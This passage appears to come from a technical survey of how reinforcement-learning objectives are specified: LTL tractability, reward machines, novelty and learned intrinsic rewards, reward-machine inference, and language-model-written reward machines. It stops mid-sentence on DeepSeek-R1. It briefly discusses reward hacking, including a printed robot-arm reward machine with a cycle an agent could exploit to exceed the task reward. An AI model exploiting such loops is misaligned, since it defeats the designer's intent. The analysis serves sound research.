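A formula can express a task exactly and still be a poor objective for learning. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021), Yang, Littman and Carbin ask which formulas allow a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, which means that the algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a limited number of samples. The limit may depend on the sizes of the environment and the formula and on the required accuracy, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities.

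A guarantee covering every environment provably exists exactly when the formula is finitary. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines a formula as finitary if there is a number of steps H such that the first H steps always settle whether a sequence satisfies it. "Reach the key within 20 steps" is finitary, with H = 20. "Eventually reach the key" is not, because an agent without the key after a million steps may still get it. "Never go near a zombie" is not either, because an agent that has avoided zombies for a million steps may still go near one on the next.

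This is because very small probabilities matter over infinite time. Suppose an agent must choose one of two rooms to stay in forever. One is perfectly safe, and in the other a zombie appears with probability 0.0001 on each step. An algorithm that spends 1,000 steps in the dangerous room has about a 90% chance of seeing no zombie, which would leave it with no evidence about which room is which. Yet staying in the safe room is certain to satisfy the formula, while staying in the other almost surely violates it. More samples would reveal this danger, but for any fixed number of samples, there is an environment where the zombie's probability is so small that they would miss it. "Eventually" fails for the same reason if one of two doors opens with a tiny probability on each attempt and the other never opens.

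With a discounted penalty, the mistake would hardly matter. If γ = 0.9 and each zombie carries a penalty of 1, the dangerous room has a value of −0.001, compared with 0 for the safe one. The difficulty therefore comes from giving the distant future full weight, not from logic as such. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* likewise concludes that no PAC algorithm exists for limit-average rewards (the average reward per step over infinite time), because they can encode the same safety rules.

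The corridor's formula, ◇(key ∧ ◇goal), is not finitary, although an agent can easily learn the corridor. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out a single guarantee for all environments, not success in a particular one. The argument also assumes that probabilities can be arbitrarily small. If a designer knew that no possible event had a probability below 0.01, the algorithm could use that bound to set its number of samples.

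### Changing the objective

One way to regain a guarantee is to give the task a deadline, which makes it finitary. The corridor task could become "fetch the key and reach the goal within 100 steps", but an agent that needs 101 steps would then fail.

Another way is to replace the formula with a discounted reward, but this can change which policy is best. Suppose one route reaches the goal for certain in 20 steps, and another reaches it in 9 steps but only half the time. The certain route is better under the formula ◇goal. With a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.9, the certain route has a value of 0.9¹⁹, or 0.14, and the risky one 0.5 × 0.9⁸, or 0.22. With γ = 0.99, the values are 0.83 and 0.46, so the certain route is better again. How high γ must be depends on the environment, which the agent doesn't know in advance.

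Shao tries to narrow this gap between theory and practice with an algorithm that learns on pairs of environment and automaton states, and tests it in a frozen lake, an office world and an environment with a probabilistic gate. The impossibility theorem doesn't prevent one algorithm from learning faster than another, so it is compatible with an improvement in sample efficiency over earlier methods.

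Another reply is to keep the reward numbers but judge their total differently. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), a survey of how researchers represent goals, cites 2025 work on objectives such as keeping a return within a given range. An agent with that objective does not always prefer a higher return, so the usual expected sum of rewards does not describe its goal.

### How the languages handle stepping stones

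A language for stepping stones has to state when the agent has reached one, what reaching it is worth, including on repeat visits, and why it helps. The languages so far do well on the condition and less well on the rest:

| Language | When is it reached? | What is it worth? | Why does it help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | implicit in the numbers | a number the designer chooses | not stated |
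| Reward machine | stated | a chosen number, or one from shaping | not stated |
| LTL formula | stated | not stated | not stated |
| SPECTRL | stated | left to the learning algorithm | not stated |
| Symbolic planning model | stated | not stated | partly stated |

A reward machine can specify that the key earns 0.5 once and nothing afterwards, but not why the bonus is 0.5. The corridor task does not determine the number either. Any positive one-time bonus keeps the three groups of policies in the same order, so 0.01 and 100 would describe the task equally well, though they could have very different effects on a learning agent.

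The axioms of Bowling and colleagues can determine what an outcome is worth to the designer, but not how large a bonus should be to help the agent learn. Under these axioms, preferences between lotteries determine a Markov reward up to its scale. A bonus of 0.5 for fetching the key would mean that fetching it and then stopping is exactly as good as a 48% chance of completing the task and otherwise achieving nothing. A designer who adds the bonus only to help the agent learn has no such preference. To that designer, a key without the goal is worthless, so the correct bonus under the axioms is 0.

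Potential-based shaping calculates the added reward, but someone still has to choose the potential, which may also depend on the agent's history.

Of these languages, only the planning model can express why the key is a better stepping stone than cell 5. But it doesn't predict how much a bonus will help a particular learner, which depends on how the learner explores and updates its estimates.

A deeper reason for this gap is that, under Abel and Ho's definition of meaning, the benefit of a stepping-stone reward is not part of what the reward means. They treat a reward function as an expression in a language and the preferences it creates between policies as its meaning. On this view, potential-based shaping changes the form of a reward without changing its meaning, like changing a sentence from active to passive. A shaped reward and the original therefore mean the same thing even when an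 agent learns a hundred times faster from one of them. Abel and Ho count this benefit among the practical advantages of a form. Abel and colleagues likewise distinguish reward that defines a task from reward that serves as "bread crumbs", and leave the effect on learning to future work.

### Why a finite machine cannot reward novelty

Novelty bonuses are harder still to express, because they depend on what the agent has done throughout its training. Suppose an agent in cell 0 has the key and keeps pushing against the left wall. A reward machine that reads events in the environment receives the same input on every step. If it has m states, it must return to an earlier state within m steps, and from then on its rewards repeat in a cycle. The count bonus 1/√N keeps falling and never repeats, so no finite reward machine can reproduce it exactly.

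A finite reward machine could approximate a count bonus by stopping the count at 100 visits, when the bonus has fallen to 0.1. But keeping separate counts from 0 to 100 for all 12 states of the corridor would take 101¹², or about 10²⁴, machine states. A bonus for first visits only would take 2¹², or 4,096. The machine would also have to keep its state between episodes, whereas an ordinary reward machine restarts with each one. Machines with counters or variables can store the counts much more compactly, so count bonuses are a problem for finite machines but not for every formal language.

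Bonuses for prediction error pose another problem because they depend on the learner as well as its history. In random network distillation, two agents that have seen the same screens can receive different bonuses if their networks started with different random weights. No machine that reads only events in the environment can distinguish these agents, even with unlimited memory. The designer could add an event called "surprising" that occurs whenever the prediction error is high, and a machine with one state could then reward it. But the learner's network would then define surprise, rather than the formal specification.

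Novelty bonuses are also outside the comparison by Subramani and colleagues, because it covers only objectives that give a fixed ordering of policies in a given environment. Under a count bonus, a policy that visits the left side of the corridor may rank first today and last after the agent has spent a week there.

### The cost of naming events

Every named event, whether "surprising" or "key", needs a labelling function, which limits what a formal language can express in practice. In the comparison of the 17 formalisms, machines and formulas can refer directly to every state and action, but a real specification can refer only to named events. If two histories produce the same events, a simple reward machine must give them the same reward. For example, if the labelling function for the coffee task has no event for fetching coffee, no simple reward machine over its events can reward only the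 deliveries that include coffee.

Errors in the labels can also leave the machine in the wrong state permanently. Suppose a robot in the corridor uses a camera to detect the key, and the detector wrongly reports it on 1% of steps. A random search for the key takes 24 steps on average, and the chance of at least one false report in that time is 21%. A single false report moves the machine to "has key", from which it has no transition back. An agent that goes left in "no key" and right in "has key" would then walk to the locked door and push against it indefinitely.

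In the corridor and the office world, the program that simulates the environment can easily supply correct labels. Kulkarni and colleagues needed a custom program to detect a key on a video game's screen. For a robot with a camera, the designer may need to train a detector on labelled images before the reward machine can receive any events, and the quality of that detector limits how well the agent can follow the specification.

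## Can stepping-stone rewards be learned from experience?

None of these languages determines how large a bonus for the key should be, because the best size depends on the learner. A designer can find a good size by training copies of the same agent with different bonuses and keeping the bonus whose agent does best at the task. Researchers have automated this kind of search, first for the numbers in a reward and then for the machine that connects events to rewards.

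### The best reward for a limited agent

In their 2010 paper, Singh and colleagues turned the search into a definition. A fitness function F scores everything an agent does in its lifetime, including its mistakes while it is still learning. The optimal reward function for an agent A is

r* = arg max over r of E[F(h)]

where h is the history that results when A learns from reward r in an environment that comes at random from some distribution. The candidates for r include a reward that simply equals fitness, so the best reward can never do worse than that one on average. It can do better because F scores the behaviour that comes out of learning, whereas r is only what the agent learns from.

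One of their experiments puts a simulated bird in a 3 × 3 grid divided into three dead-end corridors. There is a worm at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of another. Fitness is the number of worms the bird eats in 10,000 steps. The bird can detect a worm only from the worm's own cell. It builds a model of its environment and always follows the best plan in that model, but the model ignores the past, so it wrongly predicts worms in places where the bird has eaten before.

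The researchers searched for the best reward of the form

r(s, a) = b₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took action a in state s. The results are averages over 200 environments:

| Reward | b₁ | b₂ | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the bird moves at random) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

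With the fitness reward, the bird usually got stuck and did far worse than a bird that moved at random. Under the best reward, a meal is worth 0.147, while an action the bird last took ten steps ago is worth 0.89, about six times as much. Unlike the count bonus 1/√N, the bonus for an action recovers when the bird hasn't taken it for a while, so the bird never stops exploring.

An unlimited agent would not need the bonus. If the bird knew how worms appear and remembered where it had looked, it could work out the best way to search from a reward given only for eating.

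A longer life would reduce the need for a bonus in the corridor, but it would not fix the bird's faulty model. Potential-based shaping cannot help the bird either, because it does not change which policies are best, and the policy that is best under the bird's model is a bad policy.

The same paper's experiment with boxes includes a version where the agent lives for 20,000 steps and there is no food for the first 10,000. To eat, it has to open a closed box and eat on the next step. Of the 54,000 reward functions the researchers tried, the best gave a hungry agent −0.01 just after it opened a box and −0.05 the rest of the time. The smaller penalty was enough to make the agent practise opening boxes, so it was ready when the food arrived. Some other reward functions made it keep both boxes open more often, but then it neglected to eat.

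The boxes were in different corners in different environments, so the reward could not usefully encode a route to them. Barto, Singh and Lewis write in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that a good reward should capture what the environments have in common, while the values an agent learns should capture what is specific to its own environment. If the key were in a different cell in each corridor, the best reward would be for getting the key rather than for entering cell 0.

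### Adjusting a reward by its effect on learning

Trying thousands of reward functions is practical only for tiny problems. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, instead adjust the reward while a single agent is learning. The agent's policy has parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and the intrinsic reward has parameters ψ. Each round starts with an inner update, which changes the policy in the direction that increases its expected return from both rewards:

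θ′ = θ + α ∇_θ J_total(θ), where J_total counts extrinsic + β × intrinsic reward

An outer update then changes the intrinsic reward in the direction that increases the extrinsic return of the new policy:

ψ′ = ψ + α′ ∇_ψ J_ext(θ′)

Here α and α′ are step sizes. The extrinsic return does not contain ψ, but it depends on ψ through the policy update, so the chain rule gives

∇_ψ J_ext(θ′) = ∇_θ′ J_ext(θ′) × ∇_ψ θ′

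The first factor measures how the return from the task changes with the policy. The second measures how a different intrinsic reward would have changed the policy update. For one action aₜ in an episode, it is

∇_ψ θ′ = αβ [Σ γ^(i−t) ∇_ψ r_int(sᵢ, aᵢ)] ∇_θ log π(aₜ | sₜ), where the sum is over steps i from t onwards

so raising the intrinsic reward on later steps makes the update favour aₜ more strongly.

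To see this in the corridor, suppose the agent makes a single choice at the start. With probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) it fetches the key and goes on to the goal, and otherwise it walks to the locked door and gives up. Let ψ be the bonus for the key, with θ = 0, ψ = 0 and α = β = 1. Then:

- J_total = p × (0.43 + 0.81ψ), so the inner update raises θ from 0 to 0.11.
- A larger bonus would have raised θ by more, at a rate of 0.25 × 0.81 = 0.20.
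- The extrinsic return rises with θ′ at a rate of 0.11.

The product is 0.02, which is positive, so the outer update increases the bonus. The product shrinks as p approaches 1, so the bonus's final size depends on the course of learning as well as the task. If the agent never went on to the goal after fetching the key, the extrinsic return would be 0 for any value of p, and the bonus would not change.

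This method also avoids having to define novelty. *Learning Intrinsic Rewards as a Bi-Level Optimization Problem* points out that researchers have no agreed measure of it.

Zheng and colleagues added the learned reward to A2C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, on 15 Atari games. Scores, adjusted for human scores, improved on all 15 games and by more than 10% on nine. On every game except Space Invaders and Asterix, the learned reward also did better than a small constant bonus for staying alive. The researchers tried 24 combinations of settings for the learned reward and reported the best results, while A2C kept its default settings, so tuning may explain some of the gain. They also chose games on which A2C already did well, which leaves out games like Montezuma's Revenge.

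A second test used sparser rewards, with five simulated robots receiving their accumulated reward only every 20 steps. The learned intrinsic reward helped four of the robots but made the fifth, a four-legged one, perform worse. In three cases, a policy trained on the intrinsic reward alone did about as well as one trained on both rewards, so the intrinsic reward must have contained a good deal of information about the task.

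Looking more than one policy update ahead is harder. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested two methods of estimating the outer gradient in small environments. The two methods were about equally accurate for one inner update, but after five, one method's estimates correlated poorly with the true gradient.

### Rewards that last a lifetime

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) returns to judging a reward function over whole lifetimes. Each lifetime starts with a new random policy and a new task from some distribution, and only the reward function carries over. The agent learns from the intrinsic reward alone, while the outer update adjusts that reward to increase the extrinsic return over the lifetime. The reward function is a recurrent neural network, whose memory lets the reward depend on everything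 that has happened in the lifetime so far. Computing the exact gradient through thousands of policy updates is infeasible, so the algorithm differentiates through five at a time and uses a learned value function to estimate the remaining return.

The researchers tested this in four grid worlds:

| Environment | What the agent has to do | What varies | Episodes per lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | find an invisible goal in four rooms | the goal's location, between lifetimes | 200 |
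| Random ABC | go to one of three objects | the objects' rewards, between lifetimes | 50 |
| Key-Box | get a key, then open one of three boxes | the boxes' rewards, between lifetimes | 5,000 |
| Non-stationary ABC | go to one of three objects | A and C swap rewards every 250 episodes | 1,000 |

In Random ABC, the reward for A is between −1 and 1, for B between −0.5 and 0, and for C between 0 and 0.5. An agent with only one episode should choose C, which is worth 0.25 on average, compared with 0 for A. But an agent that tries both A and C and then keeps to the better one earns about 0.40 in each later episode. Ignoring discounting, it earns 19.3 over a lifetime, compared with 12.5 for always choosing C. The learned reward produced nearly this behaviour. It encouraged the agent to visit A and C in the first few episodes and then return to whichever was better, and it discouraged visits to B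 throughout.

In Empty Rooms, the learned reward led the agent to unvisited places until it found the goal, then stopped encouraging exploration. A count bonus and a curiosity bonus kept rewarding exploration after the agent found the goal. In Non-stationary ABC, the reward for the agent's current favourite became negative a few episodes before the swap. This made the policy more random, and the agent adapted faster.

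Key-Box is the environment most similar to the corridor, because the agent needs the key but gets no extrinsic reward for collecting it. Agents trained on the extrinsic reward never learned to open a box, while agents trained on the learned reward came close to the best possible exploration. The locations of the agent, key and boxes changed in every episode, giving over three billion possible states, so the learned reward could not have just encoded a fixed route.

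Access to the lifetime's history was crucial in the experiments. Judging the reward by the return over a whole lifetime rather than one episode also helped in every environment except Empty Rooms. In Random ABC, for example, a disappointing visit to A scores poorly under an episodic objective, although the agent learns from it which object to choose for the rest of its life.

These comparisons leave out the steps needed to learn the reward itself. With the researchers' reported settings, that took roughly a billion steps for Key-Box, while a new agent's lifetime is at most 500,000 steps. Learning the reward is worthwhile only if many agents will use it.

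### What to do and how to do it

A designer could transfer a policy instead of a reward. Zheng and colleagues describe a policy as knowledge of how to behave and a reward as knowledge of what to achieve. They compared their method with two that transfer policies. MAML learns starting parameters that adapt to a new task after a few updates, and RL² trains a recurrent policy that adapts through its memory.

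When nothing about the agent changed, transferring a policy had clear advantages. MAML and RL² both did well from the first episode because their agents already knew how to move around. An agent with the learned reward acted randomly at first and improved only as it learned. It eventually did better than MAML and about as well as RL², but RL² was better overall. The researchers acknowledge that this delay is a general drawback of storing knowledge in rewards, which can influence behaviour only through learning. They don't claim that rewards are a better place to store knowledge than policies.

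The advantage reversed when the researchers changed the effects of the actions in Random ABC, so that "left" moved the agent right and "up" moved it down. Both transferred policies did poorly, while new agents could still learn from the old reward. The reward also worked for agents with four extra diagonal moves and for agents that used Q-learning, although it had been developed with a different learning algorithm. It is unclear how to apply the transferred policies in either case.

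In the corridor, for example, a policy that moves left until it has the key will walk to the locked door if someone swaps the controls, but a reward for getting the key is as useful as before. However, the evidence for this kind of transfer comes from a single 5 × 5 room, and swapping the controls is about the worst change for a policy. If someone moved the key instead, both the policy and a reward for entering cell 0 would fail.

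### Inferring a reward machine

A recurrent network can reward an agent for getting the key, but nobody can read from its weights that the key has to come before the goal. Other researchers therefore try to learn the reward machine itself. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the agent has a labelling function and observes its rewards, but doesn't know the machine that produces them. Their algorithm, JIRP, works as follows:

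1. Start with a guess at the machine, and train the agent with it, using an earlier version of CRM.
2. Record a trace of each episode, which lists the events and the reward on every step.
3. If the machine would have given different rewards for the same events, store the trace as a counterexample.
4. Find the smallest machine that agrees with all the counterexamples, and continue from step 1.

Deciding whether a consistent machine with at most k states exists is NP-complete. JIRP uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Starting with k = 1, JIRP writes a formula that is satisfiable exactly when a consistent machine with k states exists, and increases k until the solver succeeds. For large problems, the researchers recommend faster approximate methods.

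In the version of the corridor where the door is always open, the agent gets a reward at the goal only if it has already visited the key. One trace contains "goal" with a reward of 0, and another contains "key" and then "goal" with a reward of 1. A machine with one state cannot give two different rewards for "goal", so the solver rejects k = 1. With k = 2, it finds a machine that changes state at the key, which gives the agent its subgoal.

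In the original corridor, however, the door is locked and no agent can reach the goal without the key, so a one-state machine that gives a reward of 1 for "goal" agrees with every possible trace. Its rewards are correct, but it leaves out the key, so HRM could not create a "fetch the key" option from it. Inference of this kind recovers the order of events that the reward depends on, but it need not recover an order that only the environment enforces, such as passing through a bottleneck that earns no reward.

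Xu and colleagues tested JIRP on tasks where the reward does depend on history. In one, a simulated car had to reach its destination while stopping for exactly one time unit at intersections on ordinary roads and never on priority roads. It received a reward only at the end. JIRP found the best policy within 100,000 steps, while Q-learning with extra memory and a deep hierarchical method earned almost no reward after up to two million steps.

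*Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2019) presents a related method, ISA, which learns a subgoal automaton whose transitions carry logical conditions such as "key and not zombie". ISA finds the automaton with inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that account for a set of examples. The designer has to supply the observable events, and the algorithm learns a new automaton whenever the current one does not recognize a trace. In grid worlds, agents with learned automata did about as well as agents given them in advance. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020) extends this result to continuous environments. It also guarantees that the automaton has as few states as possible, so nothing in ISA would favor including the key in the locked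 corridor either.

### Noisy rewards and wrong labels

JIRP requires the reward machine to match the observed rewards exactly, which makes it fragile when rewards are noisy. If the reward for reaching the goal is 0.95 in one episode and 1.04 in another after identical events, no ordinary reward machine fits both traces. Even when the traces don't contradict each other, the solver may keep adding states to fit the noise.

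*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* presents an inference algorithm for this case. The designer must supply the labelling function and a bound ε on the noise. A machine fits a trace if every observed reward is within ε of the machine's average output for that step. When a new trace doesn't fit, the algorithm first tries to adjust the averages while keeping the structure, and solves for a new structure only if that fails.

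The bound ε must be small enough to distinguish different rewards. In the corridor with the open door, ε = 0.1 still separates a reward of 0 from a reward of 1. With ε = 0.5, a single output that averages 0.5 would fit both, and the machine would no longer need to record the key. The convergence proof therefore assumes that noise never hides the difference between two outputs with different averages.

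Over 10 runs of the mining task, this algorithm learned the best policy faster than a method that replayed each counterexample 20 times and averaged the rewards. JIRP timed out trying to build larger and larger machines. In a farming task, the same events almost never happened twice, so the replay method got stuck collecting its samples. All three did equally well when the researchers removed the noise.

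Wrong labels cause a similar failure, and a wrong label in a single state of the environment may be enough. If a camera misses the key in one episode, the agent may receive a reward of 1 at "goal" after recording the same events that earned 0 before. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) warns that a consistent machine may then not exist, and the search can continue to ever larger machines.

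### Learning the events as well

Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, drop the labelling function. A neural network reads the raw observation and gives a probability p_j to each of a fixed number of symbols, which take the place of named events. The machine's state is also a set of probabilities, q, which it updates on each step:

qₜ = Σ p_j (qₜ₋₁ T_j), where the sum is over symbols j

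The table T_j gives the probability of each transition when symbol j occurs, and the table R converts qₜ into predicted rewards. Suppose the machine is certainly in "no key" and the network gives the key symbol a probability of 0.9. If that symbol always leads to "has key" and the others change nothing, the machine is then in "has key" with probability 0.9. Because every step is a smooth calculation, the algorithm can train the network and the tables together by comparing predicted rewards with observed ones.

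The designer no longer names any events, but still has to choose the number of symbols and states. In the experiments, an agent had to visit items in a grid, sometimes in a given order and sometimes while avoiding other items. It saw either its coordinates or an image. Agents using the method generally earned more reward during training than agents with recurrent networks, and using 30 machine states instead of 5 made little difference. But there were only five runs per task, and the researchers gave the method the correct number of symbols, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

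Dewidar and Umili also call the result far more explainable than a recurrent network. But the learned symbols have no names, so a person would have to work out that, say, symbol 3 means the key. The experiments measured reward and did not test whether people can do this.

### When the agent never succeeds

All these methods learn which events matter from differences in reward. If the agent has never reached the goal, there are no differences to learn from:

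| Method | What the designer supplies | What happens while every reward is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-gradient reward | a policy-gradient learner and, for lifetime rewards, a range of tasks | the outer gradient is 0, so the reward gets no guidance |
| JIRP | named events | no trace contradicts a machine that always pays 0 |
| Subgoal automata | named events | no trace shows which events lead to the goal |
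| Stochastic reward machines | named events and a bound on noise | no trace contradicts a machine that pays 0 on average |
| Neural reward machines | numbers of symbols and states | predicting 0 is always right, whatever the symbols mean |

The results for neural reward machines fit this pattern. Their advantage was largest on tasks with items to avoid. Dewidar and Umili attribute this to the immediate penalty for each violation, which gives the machine frequent feedback.

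The convergence proofs for JIRP and stochastic reward machines don't rule out this problem, because they apply only in the limit of endless exploration. In the long corridor where any wrong step ends the episode, only about one in 10²⁷ random attempts succeeds, so in practice JIRP would never replace its first machine.

A novelty bonus can help by leading the agent to its first success, which inference can then use. A designer could also learn a reward in short corridors, where random agents often succeed, and use it in long ones. A broad search over reward functions, like the one with the boxes, has a better chance than a gradient, because some of its 54,000 candidates may lead to success by luck.

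The event names in failed episodes do contain a clue. If an agent has picked up the key a thousand times without reaching the goal, the event "key" appears in a thousand traces. A person reading those traces would immediately guess that there is something to unlock, but JIRP learns nothing from the name because it treats it as an arbitrary symbol.

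## Can natural language take the place of a formal one?

A language model trained on human text can guess, as a person would, what a key is for. A designer could therefore describe the corridor in a sentence and let the model choose the stepping stones. The model could translate the sentence into a formal specification before the agent starts training, or score the agent's behaviour directly.

### From a sentence to a reward machine

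Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, use a formal specification. One of their tasks, DoorKey, is much like the corridor in two dimensions: the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a green square. Their method has four steps:

1. The designer describes the task in words and supplies an image of the environment.
2. A language model writes a reward machine in a fixed text format. A second model, the critic, checks, among other things, whether any event is missing and whether the rewards allow reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way that defeats its purpose. The critic then asks for changes. A person can take the critic's place.
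3. The language model writes a Python function for each event. The function for "has key", for example, reads the simulator's internal state to see whether the agent is carrying a key.
4. The language model writes an instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". An encoder turns the instruction into a list of numbers, which the agent receives with each observation.

The finished machine for DoorKey gives 0.2 for getting the key, −0.2 for losing it, 0.3 for opening the door and 1 for reaching the goal. The agent learns from the sum of these rewards and the task's own reward.

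On three harder tasks with keys and doors, a DQN agent with such a machine came close to the highest possible reward. Neither plain DQN, nor DQN with the intrinsic curiosity module, nor a language model that chose the actions itself made any progress. In a Minecraft-like world, the agent had to gather wood, stone and iron before it could mine a diamond. PPO with a machine consistently finished the task, while PPO alone barely started it. Each result is an average over three runs.

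These comparisons show that a machine helps, but not that a language model writes one as well as an expert, because none of the other agents had a machine. People also helped with some of the machines. In one task, a person pointed out that the agent might drop the key after picking it up, and in another, someone asked for more intermediate rewards. For a simulated robot arm, a person rescaled the rewards because the agent learned to grasp objects without moving them. The machines for DoorKey and the diamond task needed no such help.

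The instructions in step 4 let an agent apply what it learns on one task to others. In a test with up to ten tasks at once, agents did best with both the machine's rewards and its instructions. With the rewards alone, an agent has no information about which subgoal it is pursuing. An agent trained on two tasks also solved a third without further training, because the new machine's instructions resembled ones it had trained on.

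### Detecting events in images

A robot with a camera has no simulator state for a Python function to read. *RM-VLM* replaces these functions with a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. A language model first writes a list of events for all the tasks in an environment, then a machine for each task. The vision-language model marks the frames in recorded episodes where each event holds.

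The experiments include a direct test of whether the machine is necessary. In two of the comparison methods, the same vision-language model received the whole command in words and either estimated the agent's progress or judged whether it had succeeded. The table shows how often the trained agents completed some of the tasks:

| Task | Better of the two methods without a machine | RM-VLM |
|---|---|---|
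| Visit a red, a green and then a blue triangle | 31% | 100% |
| Visit six objects, with rules about their order | 0% | 98% |
| Open a drawer and a window | 73% | 98% |
| Put a cube into a drawer | 6% | 87% |
| Pick up a ball, a box and another ball | 44% | 93% |

Memory explains part of the difference. In a separate test, the vision-language model estimated progress on the task "reach a triangle, then a circle" from shuffled frames. The correlation between its estimates and the true order was 0.54. It rose to 0.88 when the researchers coloured visited objects yellow, and to 0.99 when they split the task at the triangle, as a reward machine would.

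However, the agents in the table learned with machines that experts had written. The researchers tested the language model's own machines separately, and 114 of 120 were equivalent to the experts' versions. When they gave the model the experts' event names, it produced a correct machine in all 120 attempts if they asked it to break the task into parts first, but in only 87 if they asked for the whole machine at once.

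Vision-language models also make mistakes, which can leave an ordinary machine in the wrong state. RM-VLM instead keeps a probability, or belief, for each machine state. After each frame it updates them:

new belief in u′ ∝ Σ [belief in u × P(the machine moves from u to u′ and the detector gives this report)], where the sum is over machine states u

The last factor depends on the detector's error rates and on how likely each event is in each machine state. The agent's reward is the change in the expected total reward the machine has given so far.

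Suppose the corridor's machine gives 0.5 for the key. The detector reports that the agent is holding the key in 90% of frames where this is true and 1% where it is false. An agent without the key picks it up on one step in 24. A single false report then has these effects:

| Frame | Detector's report | Belief in "has key" | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | key (false) | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 2 | no key | 0.29 | −0.25 |
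| 3 | no key | 0.05 | −0.12 |

Two correct frames take back almost all of the mistaken reward.

This correction made a large difference with the drawer and window. The vision-language model correctly judged whether the window was fully open in only 59% of frames, while always answering "no" would have been correct in 64%. An agent that treated every label as correct opened both in 59% of attempts. An agent that used beliefs succeeded in 98% of attempts, the same as with perfect labels.

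On a task that required closing and locking both, beliefs gave 53% and perfect labels gave 97%. The paper attributes the gap to imperfect labels, but a different learning algorithm reached 92% without perfect labels, so they cannot be the whole explanation. The method also needs a sample of correctly labelled frames to measure the detector's error rates.

### Which mistakes a formal version reveals

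The six faulty machines in RM-VLM's test were malformed, some because the same event led to two different states. A program can find such a mistake before training starts.

A program can also add up the rewards. Creus Castanyer and colleagues argue that their machines preserve the best policies if no cycle of machine states has a positive total reward and finishing earns more than everything an agent can collect without finishing. They say that all their machines meet both conditions, but the printed machine for the robot arm does not. It gives 0.20 for getting near the object, 0.40 for grasping it and −0.40 for dropping it, and dropping it returns the machine to its first state. An agent that repeats this cycle gains 0.20 each time. After 15 repetitions it has 3.0, more than the 2.9 for doing the whole task.

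The loop remained even though the critic's instructions mention reward hacking and a person adjusted these numbers. The agents still learned most of the robot tasks, so they may never have found the loop. In the printed machine for the diamond task, the rewards for stone, iron and the diamond are assigned to transitions that the machine doesn't have. This is probably a printing error, since the agent learned to reach the diamond. A program could detect both the loop and the misassigned rewards without being given the meaning of the task's terms.

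It couldn't detect that the agent might drop the key, because nothing in the machine describes what agents can do. It would also miss an event function that doesn't match its name. In one of the tasks, the function for "entered goal room" only checks whether the agent is in the leftmost five columns. If the map were reversed, the same machine would reward the agent for entering the wrong room.

### Rewards without a machine

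A language model can also write the reward as ordinary code. *Eureka* (2023) uses GPT-4 to write several reward functions, trains agents with them, and then has GPT-4 improve them based on the results. Its rewards matched or beat human-written ones on every task in one set of simulated robot tasks and on 15 of 20 in another. Some of the successful rewards were only weakly correlated with the human ones.

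Code is a formal language too, so the same inputs always produce the same reward. Eureka's search also tests the size of each reward on a learner, while writing a reward machine in advance involves no such test. But Eureka's code need not list subgoals or their order, so a designer may discover a mistake only from the behaviour of a trained agent.

Direct scoring has weaker support. Quadros, Silva and Alves (2025), in *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, asked a language model to rate each new state in DoorKey from 0 to 10 for how much it would help the agent. They added this score to a novelty bonus and reported a significant improvement, but they ran each method only three times, and the results don't support that claim. Two runs with the language model reached average rewards between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third almost completely failed. With the novelty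 bonus alone, one run also failed, but another did better than all three runs with the language model. A score for each state can also encourage loitering, like any bonus that an agent can collect repeatedly.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues tried a related approach, in which the reward was the similarity between an image of the environment and a description of the finished task. The agents made no progress on any of the tasks tested.

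Language can help with exploration even when nobody specifies a subgoal. Mu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions*, reward an agent for reaching states with new descriptions, such as "you kill the minotaur". One of their methods extends NovelD, which rewards moving from familiar states to less familiar ones, by adding this bonus:

bonus = max(N(ℓₜ) − αN(ℓₜ₋₁), 0) if description ℓₜ is new in this episode, otherwise 0

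Here N(ℓ) is the novelty of description ℓ, which the researchers measure with random network distillation, and α is a constant. Their other method extends AMIGo, in which a teacher network proposes goals for the agent. In the new version, the teacher proposes descriptions instead of coordinates.

Over 13 tasks in the MiniGrid and MiniHack environments, with five runs per task, the language version of AMIGo scored 47% higher than the original, and the language version of NovelD scored 85% higher than its original. Giving a fixed reward for every description failed because most descriptions were irrelevant to the goal. In MiniGrid, a task required only 6 to 12 of the 652 possible messages.

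The researchers then replaced each description with an arbitrary number. This made no significant difference to the NovelD version, but the AMIGo version did 32% better with real words. The benefit therefore came mainly from grouping similar states together, as a labelling function does, and less from what the words mean. The simulator's descriptions were always true, so these results don't reflect the errors a real detector would make.

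### Rewarding a language model's reasoning

The agent being trained can itself be a language model. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) describes its task as an MDP. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). The only reward is 1, given at the end if a program accepts the final answer, so the reward is extremely sparse.

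*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the company DeepSeek, shows that such a reward can nevertheless be enough. During training, the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the algorithm compared their rewards:

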